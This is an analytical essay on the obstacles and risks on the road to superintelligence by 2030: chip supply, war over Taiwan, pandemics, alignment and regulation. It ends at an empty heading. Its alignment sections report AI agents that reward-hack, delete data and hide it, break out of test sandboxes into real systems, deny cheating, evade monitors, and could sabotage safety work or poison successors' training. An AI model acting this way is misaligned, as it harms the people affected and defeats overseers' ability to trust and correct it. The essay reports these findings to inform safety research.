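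A company could shorten that wait by using more of its existing chips for a single training run. At OpenAI, final training runs use less than a quarter of research computing, so cancelling other work could make one run several times larger. A company could also rent chips cheaply from failing competitors. But cancelling other work would mean giving up many of the experiments that make a large run worth attempting, and the company could scale up this way only once before it needed new chips.

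The evidence is that AI has so far sped up researchers' work by two to five times, not tenfold, so it is risky to assume that automation will arrive before a crash could slow it. If full automation would otherwise come at the end of 2028, a delay of a year and a half would move it to mid-2030, leaving only months of that year for the further step to superintelligence. In a 2023 paper, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of avoiding a depression at 95%. The chance that funding keeps growing is lower, because a crash could cause such a delay without a depression.

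The timing of a crash matters as much as its depth. Chips arrive one to three years after companies order them, so a crash in 2027 could reduce the chip supply for most of the period through 2030, while a crash in late 2029 would have little effect on the AI systems that labs have built by the end of 2030.

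## How war or a pandemic could interrupt progress

A financial crash would reduce the supply of AI chips over several years, but a war over Taiwan could cut off most of it within weeks. Pandemics look less likely to disrupt AI progress. Covid-19 barely slowed the field, although a much deadlier disease could close factories that stayed open in 2020.

### What a blockade of Taiwan would stop, and when

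Taiwan makes about 92% of the world's most advanced logic chips, and TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains. The logic figure is a few years old, and TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona. But TSMC still does nearly all advanced logic production and packaging in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). South Korea makes much of the high-bandwidth memory. That production would survive a war confined to Taiwan, but AI developers can't use the memory without logic chips.

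Taiwan's chip factories need constant imports. Chipmaking can involve over 1,000 steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, and the lack of one input can halt production, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Taiwan also imports most of its fuel. *Report Launch* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 26 war games about a blockade. If no ships got through, coal would run out in the ninth week and electricity production would fall to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services. Natural gas would usually run out within ten days, Taiwan News reports.

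If Taiwan's electricity supply fell to 20% of its normal level, all manufacturing would stop, including chipmaking, according to press coverage quoted in Isegoria's *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity* (2025). TSMC alone used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, so to keep its factories running, the government would have to give them about two-fifths of the remaining power while hospitals and water pumps went short.

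A blockade might not last that long. In one of the CSIS games, the United States escorted convoys to Taiwan. Electricity fell to 35% of its peacetime level but recovered within 20 weeks, though more than a hundred merchant ships were lost and there were thousands of casualties. The German Marshall Fund (2026) considers a milder case that might hardly affect AI developers, in which China tries to "quarantine" Taiwan's main ports for several weeks and American warships escort commercial vessels through without incident.

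An invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy many of its chip factories. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The second prediction is hard to believe, because Intel, Samsung and TSMC's American plant already make advanced chips outside Taiwan.

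### How long the world could manage without new chips

Chips already in data centres would keep running. AI chips typically last only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but often this is because companies replace them with better ones, which they would no longer be able to buy. Chips physically fail more slowly than that. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost only about 9% of them in a year at that rate.

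At the growth rates used earlier, computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 7.5-fold. In a year without new chips, it would grow only threefold. That growth normally takes six and a half months, so progress would be set back by roughly five or six months. If algorithms also improved more slowly because researchers could not run more experiments, then by Cotra's square-root formula, the loss would be about nine months. Chip deliveries would therefore have to stop completely for between 16 and 26 months to delay AI by a full year.

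Plants elsewhere could replace some of the missing chips. TSMC's Arizona factory has made four-nanometre chips since early 2025, and the company has committed $165 billion to six factories and two packaging plants there, according to The Hilltop (2026). The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, but that is unlikely to happen by 2030. Even with $200 billion of spending on new plants by then, the country would hold only about 10% of the world chip market, roughly its present share, according to a Finviz summary of New York Times reporting. The Stimson Center expects American factories to supplement Taiwan's output and sees limits to how quickly production can move.

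In an emergency, a government could get more AI chips from that small share by ordering factories to stop making phone chips. Apple planned to buy more than 100 million chips from the Arizona plant in 2026. If those are the size of phone chips, the same silicon could make several million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each about 16 times as large. Packaging would be the obstacle, because in 2025 Nvidia's first wafers from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for that step. The new packaging plants may therefore matter more to AI than the next chip factory.

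### How likely a war is

US officials now worry less about a Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2027 and more about one in 2028. In late 2025 the Pentagon believed that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 (Defense News, 2026). But in March 2026 the US intelligence agencies reported that China did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026).

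The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) gives two reasons for the US assessment. An anti-corruption campaign has delayed the Chinese military's preparations and left only two active members on its seven-seat top commission. China also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. One official expects 2028 to become "pretty sporty" if the governing party, which champions a separate Taiwanese identity, wins again.

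Forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan vary widely. In November 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2028 at 10% (*Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, casens, 2022). Bettors on the site Manifold have put it at 22% for the same period and 37% for an invasion before 2030.

Most of the American and Taiwanese specialists whom Lin, Hart and colleagues surveyed for a January 2024 report thought a blockade of Taiwan was more likely than an invasion in the following five years. US Senator Tammy Duckworth thinks the same about 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026). On Metaculus, 90 forecasters put the chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 at 40%, but that is a small group, and they answered before US officials became more relaxed about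 2027.

Expert opinion shows no clear trend either. In *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), 41% of 79 specialists thought the risk of a US–China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years had risen since the year before, and 24% thought it had fallen. Michael DeSombre, a senior US diplomat, said in October 2026 that investors were overestimating the danger (*Strait war risk exaggerated*, Taipei Times, 2026). A month later, China massed more than 100 ships for an unannounced exercise that a Taiwanese official took to include practice for a blockade (Lee and Blanchard, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say*, 2026).

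### Strikes on data centres, and export controls

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, tested the AI supply chain on a smaller scale. The near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%.

Epoch AI predicted in April that this would not derail the construction of data centres, mainly because chipmakers could afford to pay more. TSMC's electricity bill in 2024 was about $3 billion, less than 3% of its revenue. The prediction has held up well so far, since Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to November. But high profits would not help chipmakers under a full blockade of Taiwan, because there would soon be no fuel to buy.

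Iran also attacked data centres belonging to Amazon and Oracle in the Gulf, and threatened a site under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. Such attacks are unlikely to slow AI much by themselves, because even the largest data centre has only a small share of the world's capacity. Losing its main site halfway through a training run could still set a company back months. Epoch AI was more concerned about investment from the Gulf states, which depends on oil exports.

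The United States has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls slow Chinese developers but leave more chips for American ones, so they do little to delay the first superintelligence if an American company is likely to build it.

Chinese export controls could do more. China processes 92% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, chipmaking machines and materials for polishing wafers. In October 2025 it began requiring licences for foreign goods containing even traces of them, then suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal. About half of the experts in Lin and colleagues' 2026 survey thought China could keep using this dominance as a weapon for up to five more years. Stocks and alternative suppliers would soften a cutoff at first, so it would probably mainly affect new factories and equipment.

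### How war could speed up AI

Governments also spend more freely during wars. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years, at a cost no peacetime government would have paid for an uncertain weapon. A government that saw AI as decisive could fund data centres through a financial crash, override local objections to them and give one project most of the country's chips.

A national project that used all the computing power in the United States would have about three times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, a gain equal to a little more than a year of growth. It could make this gain only once, and many researchers might refuse to join.

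*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expects a secret state race of this kind to leave little room for safety research. It adds that the two sides might delay AI by sabotaging each other's factories and data centres. A war that left the chip factories intact could therefore bring superintelligence sooner and make its arrival more dangerous.

### What Covid-19 did to AI

Chip production grew during the pandemic. TSMC's revenue rose by 31% in 2020 and 25% in 2021, as people working at home bought laptops and used more online services. The chip shortage mostly affected older kinds of chip. Carmakers had cancelled orders in early 2020, and by the time demand returned, chipmakers had given their production capacity to other customers. According to the Stimson Center, a lack of these "mature" chips closed car and appliance assembly lines around the world. The Baker Institute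 (2024) argues that a long stoppage in Taiwan would be far worse, because it would halt production itself.

The pandemic disrupted construction more. In April 2020 Facebook cut its planned investment for the year from $17–19 billion to $14–16 billion, mainly because lockdowns had stopped building work. It moved much of the spending to 2021.

Scientists also worked less at first. Kyle Myers and colleagues surveyed researchers in the United States and Europe in April 2020 and found that their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Research time fell most in laboratory sciences such as biochemistry and least in fields such as mathematics and computer science. AI researchers could use their chips from home, and the data centres needed few people on site. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received about 40% more papers in 2020 than in 2019.

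AI progress showed no sign of delay during the Covid-19 pandemic. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and in August 2022 finished training GPT-4, which used 60 to 70 times as much computing power. Nobody can know how fast AI would have advanced without the pandemic, and cheap borrowing and higher demand for online services may have offset some harm.

### A deadlier pandemic

Covid-19 was a mild test because it killed relatively few people of working age. If a disease killed 10% or more of those it infected, many workers would refuse to come in, including some whose jobs cannot be done from home. Chip factories need engineers on site and visits from equipment suppliers. Power stations, water systems and data centres need repairs.

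Some workplaces could seal themselves off. New York's grid operator housed control-room staff on site in spring 2020, and Chinese chipmakers kept factories running through the 2022 Shanghai lockdown by having workers live inside. This would be harder for the hundreds of companies that supply a factory. But by the estimate above, a complete six-month halt in chip deliveries would delay AI progress by only about three to five months, if the power stayed on. More capable AI would also make research less dependent on healthy staff.

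Marco Marani and colleagues, who studied four centuries of epidemics, estimated in 2021 that a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 has about a 2% chance of starting in any given year. AI may add to the risk of a deliberate or accidental release from a laboratory. In estimates the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, the median of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 had already done so that spring. The experts' median estimate was 0.4% if AI models had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

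### From a yearly risk to a delay

A yearly risk of 2% leaves a 98% chance of getting through each year. The chance of at least one such event in the four years to the end of 2030 is therefore:

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8%

To interrupt progress, a war or pandemic must both happen and delay AI substantially. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies a 10% chance of an economic depression by a 50% chance that it causes such a delay. The table uses the same method for war and pandemics, and the figures in its fourth column are rough guesses.

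| Event | Risk per year | Risk by the end of 2030 | Chance that it delays AI by a year or more | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade or war over Taiwan, at the Metaculus rate | 12% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| The same, at half that rate | 6% | 22% | 25% | 5–6% |
| Pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 or worse | 2% | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 1.5% | 6% | 5% | 0.3% |

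The guess for Taiwan is 25% because a year's delay probably requires badly damaged factories or a blockade much longer than those in the war games. The two guesses for pandemics are low because Covid-19 caused no visible delay, and an epidemic with 100,000 deaths would be far smaller than Covid-19. Even if both pandemic guesses were five times too low, pandemics would still add less to the risk than Taiwan does at the Metaculus rate.

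Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are more pessimistic, giving a 70% chance that war won't derail progress and a 90% chance that pandemics won't, but their estimates cover 20 years. They also argue that AI makes war more likely, since a country that expects to lose its markets and military strength to a rival's AI has a reason to attack early. If they are right, assuming a constant yearly risk of war understates the danger when superintelligence is close.

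## What a safe arrival would require

If no crash, war or ban delays superintelligence, it could arrive by 2030 and do great harm. For it to arrive safely, AI systems have to pursue what their developers intend, and the developers have to be able to tell when a system doesn't. Companies have to protect their models from thieves and stop customers from using them to cause mass harm. Institutions have to prevent a small group from using superintelligence to take power. All of this depends on people finding and fixing problems, and faster AI progress leaves them less time to do so.

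### Systems that pursue what their developers intend

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so the model can learn to collect the reward without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example from tests by the security start-up Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

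Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
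| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The wide spread suggests that cheating depends a lot on how a company trains its models, and that companies can reduce it. But Gray Swan can count only the cheating that its staff know how to recognise. A much stronger system might find shortcuts they had not thought of, or notice that it was being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean about 8,000 cases in a million research tasks.

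A low score on one test is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model at the top of the table, in hacking simulations with its safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two older OpenAI models.

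Telling models not to cheat helps, but not enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one.

In 2026 this kind of behaviour also affected real computer systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity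 incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online.

The incidents were partly ordinary human security failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Encouragingly, Forkast reports that the newest of the three models in the first cases Anthropic disclosed identified its target as real and stopped without prompting.

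These models went too far in trying to finish a task that people had given them, and there is no sign that they had a secret plan. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, calls this "bounded misalignment" in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a personal essay from July 2026. He argues that when a current model fails at a task, the failure is usually related to the task. The model may take an instruction too literally or break a common-sense rule to carry it out, but it does not pretend to work on one thing while pursuing an unrelated goal.

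Barak does not rule out that such scheming will appear in more capable systems, but he takes some comfort that today's models are already capable of long plans and still do not seem to scheme. The incidents can't settle whether more capable systems will scheme, because they involved models that people could still catch and stop. They do show that a system can cause damage without a hostile goal, and a much stronger system that was just as reckless could cause far more.

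### Noticing when they do not

Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, and can block a harmful step before the agent takes it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that this is getting more difficult. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models that testers told to escape from weak simulated environments also evaded a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these changes came faster than the institute had expected.

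These tests measured what models can do when told to, so they are not evidence that models would hide anything unprompted. But they are more relevant to superintelligence than the incidents are, because they show that the ability to think without writing has grown along with general ability. If that trend continues, the strongest systems will be the hardest to monitor. Developers may be able to change this, for example by choosing designs that keep reasoning in readable text, though that could reduce performance somewhat.

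Asking a model what it did is not a reliable way to find out. AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Adding monitors helps only if they fail in different ways. In a hypothetical case where three monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions, only 0.8% get past all three if their mistakes are independent, but 20% do if the monitors are copies of one model with the same blind spots. Barak's optimism depends on this difference. With bounded misalignment, an agent and its monitor have different instructions and no shared agenda, so better monitoring keeps raising the chance of catching a failure. Extra monitors would not help if they colluded with the agent.

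Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how much AI can help find problems and how long problems can still go unnoticed. Its widest search covered about 481 million transcripts of model activity. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. A person who spent five minutes on each would have needed almost 400 working years. But an earlier, smaller search, which also relied on AI, had missed a set of transcripts, so Anthropic didn't discover an incident from January until August. METR estimates that the company's pace of progress has doubled, which would mean that seven months now bring about as much progress as 14 months did before. If the fault had been more serious, several newer models might have inherited it before anyone noticed.

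### When AI builds its successors

Once AI does most of the research, a flaw in one generation of models can shape the next. According to an Anthropic risk report, a misaligned model could cause this deliberately by doing poor work on safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to use, or poisoning later models' training data. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can teach a model of any size to misbehave when it encounters a particular phrase.

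Flaws can also spread unintentionally. For example, a model that gives confident answers higher scores might grade its successor's training. The successor would learn to sound confident and later grade the next model by the same standard. Small faults can also grow into larger ones. In August, Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to InternetUA.

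Barak thinks misalignment would probably grow or shrink through this process rather than stay exactly level. To use invented numbers again, if misalignment fell by 20% with each generation, about 11% of the original would be left after ten generations. If it rose by 20% each time, it would be about six times as large.

Developers would need to find out early which of the two was happening. They would have a year to study the first three generations if a new one came every four months, but only six weeks if automated researchers produced one every two weeks. Their tests would also have to detect a 20% change in something that nobody can yet measure well. Barak admits that a single number is a simplification, since a model can become more honest and more reckless at the same time.

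He is optimistic that companies can reduce misalignment, and thinks this depends more on investment and careful work than on new discoveries. Lifland and colleagues disagree. They think companies are "not on track" to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to improve itself would put people "in an extremely bad position". Christiano takes a position between theirs on methods, but is much closer to Lifland and colleagues on the danger. In his interview with Patel, he expects fixes for reward hacking and better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion.

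That hope has some basis. If AI can multiply the work of researchers who make models more capable, it can do the same for researchers who make them safe, and Claude's review of 9.2 million transcripts is one example. But safety research is harder to automate. A company can quickly test whether a new method raises a benchmark score, but not whether a system would still behave well once people could no longer stop it. Designing evaluations, which models still do poorly, is also a large part of safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, notes that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks. Automation will probably speed up capabilities research first, so AI's help with safety may come late unless companies deliberately give safety research more time and computing power.

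The gradual transition Altman describes would make this easier. If abilities arrive in small steps, dangerous behavior should show up first in models too weak to do much damage, and developers can correct it before the next step. Barak defends releasing each new model widely, because millions of users and outside researchers find faults that a closed laboratory would miss. That protection weakens if companies use their best models to build the next ones long before releasing those best models to the public. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) finds that risks already appear during development, before release, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

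### Security against theft

A company that stops to fix a dangerous model gains little if someone steals the model and carries on without fixing it. Christiano therefore regards weak security as a safety problem, since it makes slowing down harder just when a company most needs to. Constantin reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Christiano expects repairs to take months, possibly six to 12.

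If METR is right about Anthropic, the company's models would advance as much during the six to 12 months of repairs as they would have in one to two years at the old rate. If Lifland and colleagues are also right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the repairs might come too late to protect it. They expect China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and maybe the model itself. The method may be harder to guard, because a model's weights fill very large files while the main idea behind a new algorithm can fit in a chat message.

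AI also gives attackers more skill. In December AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberate way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke through with their safeguards off. An AI company's network should be harder to enter, but its defenders will also face stronger models than these. They can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, if they start in time.

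### Limits on misuse

A system that faithfully does what its users ask is dangerous if a user wants to kill people. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but determined users can often get around this training. In Gray Swan's tests, individual attempts to get help with biological weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance, someone who tried 24 times would have about even odds of succeeding at least once.

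An attacker who gets one such answer still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon. Companies can also watch for repeated attempts and close the account. Barak thinks the fear of detection may deter people more than refusals do. He gives the example of a North Korean intelligence officer, who might risk a refusal but not the exposure of the whole plan.

Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because cheap programming makes it easier to fix bugs and keep systems up to date. He is less sure about biological weapons. Freely downloadable models keep improving and trail the leading ones by less than a year, and nobody can monitor people who run them at home. In his view, restrictions on what models answer mainly give governments time, which they should use to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect new viruses early and prepare faster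 vaccines. Rapid AI progress shortens that time but doesn't make building a vaccine factory much quicker.

### Keeping power from concentrating

Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous if a few people controlled it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, some of whom leak documents, resign or refuse orders. Barak worries that a government could replace them with AI systems that do none of these things. Legislatures and courts have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive branch, so they might be unable to restrain the executive.

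Anthropic tries to train Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Barak shares the aim but thinks that relying on a model's character is "doomed to fail", because a model working on classified material sees too little of the world to tell a power grab from a legitimate operation, and because governments will insist on models that refuse less. He also thinks it is undemocratic for a company to build AI that decides when to disobey an elected government. He would rather give strong AI to legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens so they could watch the people in power. That assumes they stay independent and are allowed to see what the government's systems are doing.

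The conditions also conflict with one another. The surest way to prevent theft and misuse is to keep the best models inside a few well-guarded buildings, but this gives enormous power to whoever runs the buildings. Sharing the models widely reduces that power but makes misuse easier. Barak favours narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping access to the leading models open to many parties.

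### Decisions at ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in the same paper that solving alignment would leave other serious problems unsolved. They ask readers to imagine the discoveries of the century after 1925 being made in ten years. In that scenario, the United States would drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one they reached.

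People would have to make many such decisions within a short time. New weapons could include drone swarms and kinds nobody has yet imagined. Countries might race to claim resources in space. Lawmakers would have to decide whether digital minds have rights, possibly before anyone knows whether those minds can suffer. AI could also improve or distort public debate.

Superintelligent advisers could help with much of this, so some problems can wait until they exist, but agreements to share power need to be made earlier. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, every country and company has some reason to accept limits on the winner. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want work to start now on these institutions and on AI tools for negotiation and decision-making, so that governments could learn to use the tools before they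 urgently need them.

Barak guesses that if the transition goes badly, no single failure will explain it. He calls this outcome a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which grew out of many pressures and one trigger. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow data centre construction. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government restricts new models to laboratories and national security. China begins its own secret programme. Each side fears the other, until one believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

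The early steps in this story resemble delays that might otherwise seem helpful, such as slower construction and tighter control of new models. Barak still thinks a good outcome is more likely than not. Christiano is more worried about the near term and puts the risk of an AI takeover within the next year at around 10%. He thinks the risk would be significantly higher if developers pressed ahead without precautions. Mowshowitz summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

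## Regulation and deliberate slowdowns

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A deliberate slowdown could delay superintelligence for longer than a crash or a war probably would, because governments could keep it in place for as long as they liked. But neither the United States nor the European Union limits how fast companies may develop AI, and most of the American measures are voluntary.

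### Five ways to slow down

The dates in this table are rough guesses.

| Measure | Who could impose it | How soon | How outsiders could check | What it slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Congress, US states, the EU | Voluntary now, compulsory from 2027 at the earliest | Testers receive the model before the public does | Public release |
| Limits on training or on computing power for AI research | Congress, US states, perhaps the president in an emergency | Weeks after a disaster, otherwise 2028 or later | Inspectors see what the chips are running | Work inside laboratories |
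| Limits on building data centres | Local and state governments, Congress | Already in some places | Building sites are easy to see | Both, after a year or more |
| Voluntary pause | The companies | At once | Outside evaluators work inside the companies | Work inside the laboratories that join |
| International agreement | The United States and China, then others | 2028 or later | Inspectors count chips and visit data centres | Laboratories in every country that joins |

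Testing before release does the least to delay superintelligence. While testers examine a model, its developers can keep using it to build the next one. With a 30-day test, a company therefore loses a month of sales but no research time, unless the rules also cover models it uses only internally.

A limit on computing power for AI research would slow the laboratories directly. A law that cut experiment compute to a tenth would reduce research effort to about a third, by Cotra's square-root formula (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). Algorithms have supplied half to two-thirds of past progress, so if training runs kept growing as before, overall progress would continue at about 55–65% of its earlier pace.

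But AI that made researchers ten times faster would cancel the effect, because √(10 × 0.1) = 1. Governments would have to keep tightening the limit as AI improved. They would also need inspectors inside the companies, because the same chips can be used to run experiments or serve customers.

Limits on data centres would take longer to have an effect. UBS thought construction pauses could put 30% of new American capacity at risk. If the world's AI computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in 2028, with half of the new capacity in the United States, losing that 30% would leave the world with 9% less computing power at the end of the year, which is about five weeks of growth. A national ban lasting several years would have a much larger effect, though companies could build some of the blocked data centres abroad.

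A pause by one company delays superintelligence only until the next company catches up. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because if they stop, less careful people will take their place. A joint pause would avoid this, but competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that Amodei has suggested government waivers for this reason.

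### The law in December 2026

US federal law does not require companies to test frontier models before releasing them. In May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made voluntary agreements with several developers for early access to their models, according to the consultancy EY. In an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump asked for a month of access before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, which suggests that it places little burden on them. Under the testing scheme that followed in August, companies may submit models up to 30 days before release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026).

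The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, covers more of what happens inside laboratories. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training as well as after release. An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board are supposed to check that the monitoring works. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

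The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which is better suited to a case about a broken safety promise than to a general limit on research. Such a case could also lead companies to make fewer safety promises.

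California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what the largest AI company earns in eight minutes. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that companies' own safety policies helped form the basis of both state laws and the EU AI Act. These laws therefore mostly make existing practices compulsory.

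Congress could also weaken the state laws through preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making their own. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and would accept preemption only on specific points that the federal law already covers.

The EU AI Act is stricter. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, and it can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, but those rules have little to do with superintelligence. The Act's main weakness as a way to slow AI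 development is that an American company can withhold a model from Europe and still use it for research at home.

Other international efforts have so far produced declarations and proposals. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

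Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. His office announced in November that Britain would pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could include the two countries that matter most. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding.

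### What Anthropic has promised

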